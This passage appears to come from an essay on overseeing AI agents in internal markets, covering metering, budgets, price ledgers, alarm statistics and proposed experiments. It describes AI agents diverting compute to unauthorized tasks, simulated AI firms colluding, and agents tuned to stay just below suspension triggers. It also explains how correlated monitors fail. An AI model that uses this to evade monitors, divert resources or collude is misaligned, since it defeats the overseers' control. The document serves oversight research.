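AI companies that bill by the token already have this conflict of interest. The customer sees the text, but only the company sees how its model divided the text into tokens, so it could report one long word as four tokens instead of one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a company could overcharge significantly this way without raising suspicion, even if it had to disclose how the model generated the text. The paper recommends charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves. Alternatively, an outside auditor with access to the model could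 reliably identify a dishonest company after about 70 queries, according to *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025).

It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the paper's estimate was 59%.

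The researchers tested a reform in a two-year trial with 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the plants got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. The trial changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most.

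Headquarters could similarly assign a metering agent to each unit and repeat some of the agent's readings. The agent should run on a different model from the unit's, because copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. The drawback is an extra set of meters with access to every machine, which would tempt attackers.

### Hard budgets and the conservation of money

A hard budget limits waste and diversion, but it may force a unit with unexpectedly difficult jobs to stop useful work, so headquarters will be tempted to make exceptions. Experiments with computer programs in the 1990s show why exceptions are dangerous.

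*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed using markets to allocate resources among programs. The computer scientist Eric Baum then built an economy of programs called Hayek. In the version described in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), programs bid for the right to move coloured blocks, which had to be rearranged to match a target stack. The winner paid its bid to the program that had acted before it, moved some blocks, and then collected the next winner's bid or the reward for finishing. Rich programs created mutated copies of themselves, and the system deleted programs that lost money.

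Suppose program A pays $2 to act first. B pays A $5, and C pays B $8, finishes the stack and collects a $10 reward. A and B each make $3, and C makes $2. Their profits total $8, the reward minus A's opening payment, so the programs as a group can earn more only by solving more puzzles.

Suppose a useless program, D, buys control from B for $8 and sells it to C for $8 without moving anything. D makes no profit. But if the system refunded half of every payment, D would make $4 for doing nothing. When Baum and Durdanovic ran versions that didn't conserve money, the programs learned to exploit any way of creating it and neglected the hard problems. If taxes took money out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs.

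The programs also needed secure property rights. In Hayek, the program in control could refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which cost it nothing because it was paying itself. Baum and Durdanovic compared this with a rule that chose the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids. Under that rule, a $2 bid beats an $8 bid a fifth of the time, and the owner has to accept $2 for something worth $8. The lottery versions never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, while the best run of the normal version solved almost 90% of 200-block puzzles.

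Headquarters creates money in the same way when it tops up a unit that overspends, and it fails to protect property if one unit can spend another's budget. Either way, a unit's profit no longer measures what it contributed. Even if money is conserved, a coding unit might be paid for a job that only looks finished, whereas Hayek's programs collected the reward only if the blocks really matched.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later reimplementation of Hayek, and Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the idea with language models in *Economy of Minds*. They restricted each agent, for example to short answers or a single tool. On a set of mathematics problems, agents based on a small Llama model improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored without restrictions.

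The agents did better on questions about company filings, where they averaged 52.5% against 45.0% for a single unrestricted agent. Without auctions they still averaged 48.0%, but they fell to 26.0% when the system stopped creating new agents designed to correct the failures of bankrupt ones. Replacing failed agents seems to have mattered more than pricing. An overseer would also learn little from the bids, because the system set each new agent's bid just above its highest competitor's and then froze it. An agent's accumulated wealth was more informative. Qi and colleagues measured performance but didn't test whether an agent with an unauthorized goal could also accumulate wealth.

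### Buying outside and checking outside prices

Letting internal buyers use outside suppliers exposes a bad internal seller, but it can leave the organization's own chips idle and move work where headquarters can't monitor it. It also conflicts with a central part of Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, which would separate the agents' market from the open internet and real financial systems and let agents out only through monitored gateways.

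A small allowance for outside purchases would preserve much of the benefit. Suppose the coding unit may buy 100 of its 1,000 monthly hours from an approved supplier that sends its usage records straight to the overseer. If an idle internal hour would have cost $1 and an outside hour costs $3, the organization wastes at most $200 a month, compared with $2,000 if the unit bought all its hours outside. The overseer can still compare the outside machines with the internal ones. If jobs take 10 hours outside and 12 internally, the internal machines are probably slow, provided that the unit didn't send its easiest jobs outside.

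Outside benchmarks help when buyers don't bother to refuse or all the internal sellers charge too much. In September 1996, the city government of Buenos Aires began monitoring the prices that its 33 public hospitals paid for supplies. U4's *The Impact of Information and Accountability on Hospital Procurement Corruption* reports that prices fell that month, before the first comparison had circulated. Purchasing officers couldn't yet have learned from it where to buy more cheaply, so they were probably reacting to the prospect of being compared. The effect partly wore off. Mera, Weinschelbaum and Schargrodsky found in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* that the temporary fall in prices was larger than the permanent one, perhaps because some officers discovered that paying too much had few consequences.

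An overseer doesn't need an outside quote for every purchase. If the overseer checks a random 5% and a seller overcharges on 40 purchases, the chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Each quote takes some effort, and a quote for a slightly different service may mislead. Publishing the results could also do harm because, as Idowu and colleagues note, sellers can use open price data to monitor one another and keep prices high. For this reason, the European Commission once made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices. The benchmarks should therefore be visible to the overseer but not to rival sellers.

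### Who sets prices, and who can change them?

ADM's executives repriced past sales while their bonuses depended partly on the result. UBS kept internal funding cheap to help its investment bank grow. To avoid such bias, whoever sets an internal price should have no stake in any unit's profit. The drawback is that an independent price-setter knows less about the work and has to rely on figures from the units, which then have a reason to inflate them.

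An AI price-setter can also lose its independence over time. Idowu and colleagues describe regulators who gradually adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate, which is why some agencies rotate their staff. Replacing one copy of an AI price-setter with another would achieve little if both run on the same model, so headquarters would have to rotate between different models and compare the prices they set.

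Tomašev and colleagues suggest an append-only ledger, in which the software adds entries but never edits them. Recording price changes this way would make backdating much harder. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes the March price of computing in June, the code calculated from the March entry no longer matches the one stored in April's. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later code, and an overseer with an old copy of the ledger could still notice.

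Such a ledger is cheap, but it preserves false entries along with true ones, and it wouldn't stop two units from agreeing on a bad price before delivery. Headquarters could require that new prices apply only to future deliveries and that any later rebate be recorded on a separate line. This would slow some honest corrections.

### Who has to explain the differences?

Nobody at Barings had to explain why Leeson's profitable office needed so much cash. For each unexplained difference, headquarters should name someone who must explain it to a person outside the unit by a fixed date, and should not raise or renew the unit's budget until the explanation arrives. The burden of this rule depends mostly on how many differences have innocent explanations.

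Suppose an organization has 1,000 units and 10 of them divert resources. A signal, such as unusually high computing hours per job, flags 80% of the diverting units and 5% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 80% = 8

false alarms = 990 × 5% = 49.5

Only 8 of about 58 alarms, or 14%, are correct. An alarm is informative, since it raises the odds of diversion by a factor of 16, but diversion is so rare that honest units still produce most of the alarms.

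The overseer could require a second signal of the same quality before investigating. If the two signals are independent, 64% of diverting units (80% × 80%) and 0.25% of honest ones (5% × 5%) will trigger both. That gives 6.4 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so 72% of the alarms are correct. The overseer needs to collect the second signal only for the roughly 58 units that the first one flags.

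Independence is important here. If a is the chance that one signal flags a unit and r is the correlation between the two signals among units of the same kind, the chance that both flag it is

a² + r × a × (1 − a)

| Correlation between signals | Diverting units flagged twice | Honest units flagged twice | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 48% |
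| 0.5 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |

A correlation of only 0.1 almost triples the number of false alarms. Such correlations can easily arise by accident. For example, a batch of hard jobs raises an honest unit's computing hours per job and often its storage costs per job too, so the second alarm mostly repeats the first. A bill calculated from the meter is perfectly correlated with it. Better second signals come from separate records, such as an outside supplier's usage data or a repeat of a few of the unit's jobs on other machines.

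Requiring two signals also means missing some diversion. If a full investigation costs $500, investigating every unit that the first signal flags costs about $28,750 and catches eight cases of diversion. Investigating only the units that two independent signals flag costs about $4,440 and catches 6.4. The extra 1.6 catches cost about $15,200 each. That is far too much to spend recovering 200 hours of computing worth $600, but it may be well worth spending if a unit is using those hours to attack another company.

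The same arithmetic applies to Tomašev and colleagues' proposal. They expect its many layers of defence to be robust if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". The failures may be more correlated than that if one family of models supplies the units, the monitors and the AI judges that decide whether a job is complete.

### What has been tested?

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They present no experiments, but others have tested some similar measures in simulations.

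In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) combined an append-only log with penalties. In their simulated market, two AI firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. Without supervision, the firms often divided the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers ran the market 90 times without supervision, 90 times with instructions forbidding collusion, and 90 times with a program that watched the published results. When the program found signs of collusion, it could issue a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and it logged each step.

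Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the unsupervised runs but in 5.6% of the runs with penalties. The instructions alone made no reliable difference. These results are good evidence that enforcement can work on AI agents that pursue profit, but they don't show that the log mattered, because it was used together with the penalties.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also state that a penalty deters misconduct only if its probability multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain. If a unit gains $600 by diverting hours and one signal catches it 80% of the time, the fine must be at least $750. If the overseer waits for two independent signals, the fine must rise to about $940. Honest units would still be better off, since their expected fine from false alarms falls from $37.50 to about $2.30. Neither fine would deter a unit that didn't care about its account.

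*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports more discouraging results. Aiersilan and Savitt simulated taxes, random audits and circuit breakers, which suspend agents with bad records. They measured harm as the average estimated chance that an accepted deal was harmful, and welfare as the agents' total payoff. Auditing half of all deals instead of none left harm at 30% and reduced welfare by about 5%. Compared with no tax, a 30% transaction tax nearly halved welfare, while harm rose slightly.

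Aiersilan and Savitt claim that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without making the market safer. But the strictly governed market also had more badly behaved agents and different payoffs from the ungoverned one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Most of the agents also followed fixed scripts, so the rules couldn't deter them. When Aiersilan and Savitt made agents pay for the expected harm they caused, the deals stayed the same and the simulation subtracted the charge from the payoffs. Welfare therefore fell from 262 to −68, in exact proportion to the charge, while harm didn't change.

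One of their scenarios included agents designed to stay just below the level of harm that would trigger a suspension. That market had the highest welfare of the seven they tested, but its average harm was also high, at 35%. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to behave like this, and would keep some triggers secret and change them over time. If triggers are secret, though, an honest unit can't tell which records it will need to defend itself.

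### An experiment with one firm and three sets of rules

Researchers could test internal charges directly by running the same simulated firm, perhaps MiniCorp, under three arrangements:

- Under command, headquarters assigns computing hours to each unit, and the overseer gets meter readings and a list of finished jobs.
- Under chargeback, the units also have budgets and pay a fixed rate for the hours they use.
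- Under refusable prices, the units have hard budgets and may buy from an outside supplier.

All three need the same independent meter. Otherwise, an improvement under chargeback might be due to better metering and not to the bills.

In half the runs, the researchers would secretly instruct one unit to spend a sixth of its computing hours on an unauthorized task, so that each job appears to take 12 hours instead of ten. The other runs would have no diversion, but some would have innocent problems that produce the same 12-hour figure, such as slow machines or unusually hard jobs. The overseers would not know which runs included a diversion, and each would have the same amount of time to examine the records. Some overseers should be people, and others should be AI systems built on a different model from the units.

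The researchers would score each arrangement on the share of diversions the overseer caught, the share of runs without diversions in which the overseer accused someone, and the cost. Cost should include the value of unfinished work and the time agents and overseers spend on bids, bills and investigations.

If the earlier reasoning about 12-hour jobs is right, bills at a fixed rate will give overseers almost no information beyond what the meter provides. Refusable prices will help overseers recognize slow machines but won't help them much to tell diversion from hard jobs. The researchers should publish such predictions beforehand, as *AgentCity* (2026) did for another simulated agent economy. It predicted that its agents would complete at least eight of ten milestones and said that completing fewer than half would count against its rules.

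To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of diversions caught from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 90 runs with diversion under each arrangement. Adding an equal number of clean runs brings the total across the three arrangements to 540, compared with the 20 runs in which MiniCorp's designers planted problems. Detecting an increase of only ten percentage points would require almost 400 runs with diversion under each arrangement, so the first experiment should look for large effects.

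The researchers would also have to adjust for how common diversion is. If half the runs contained diversion, an overseer who catches 80% of diversions and wrongly accuses 5% of honest firms would be right in 94% of its accusations. In an organization where one unit in a hundred diverts, the same overseer would be right in only 14% of them.

This design measures detection, because the researchers fix how much the unit diverts. To measure deterrence, they could instead reward a unit for the unauthorized task and let the unit decide how many hours to spend on it. They would then need to compare both the amount diverted and the share caught, because an arrangement that deters the most obvious diversion may leave only cases that are harder to find.
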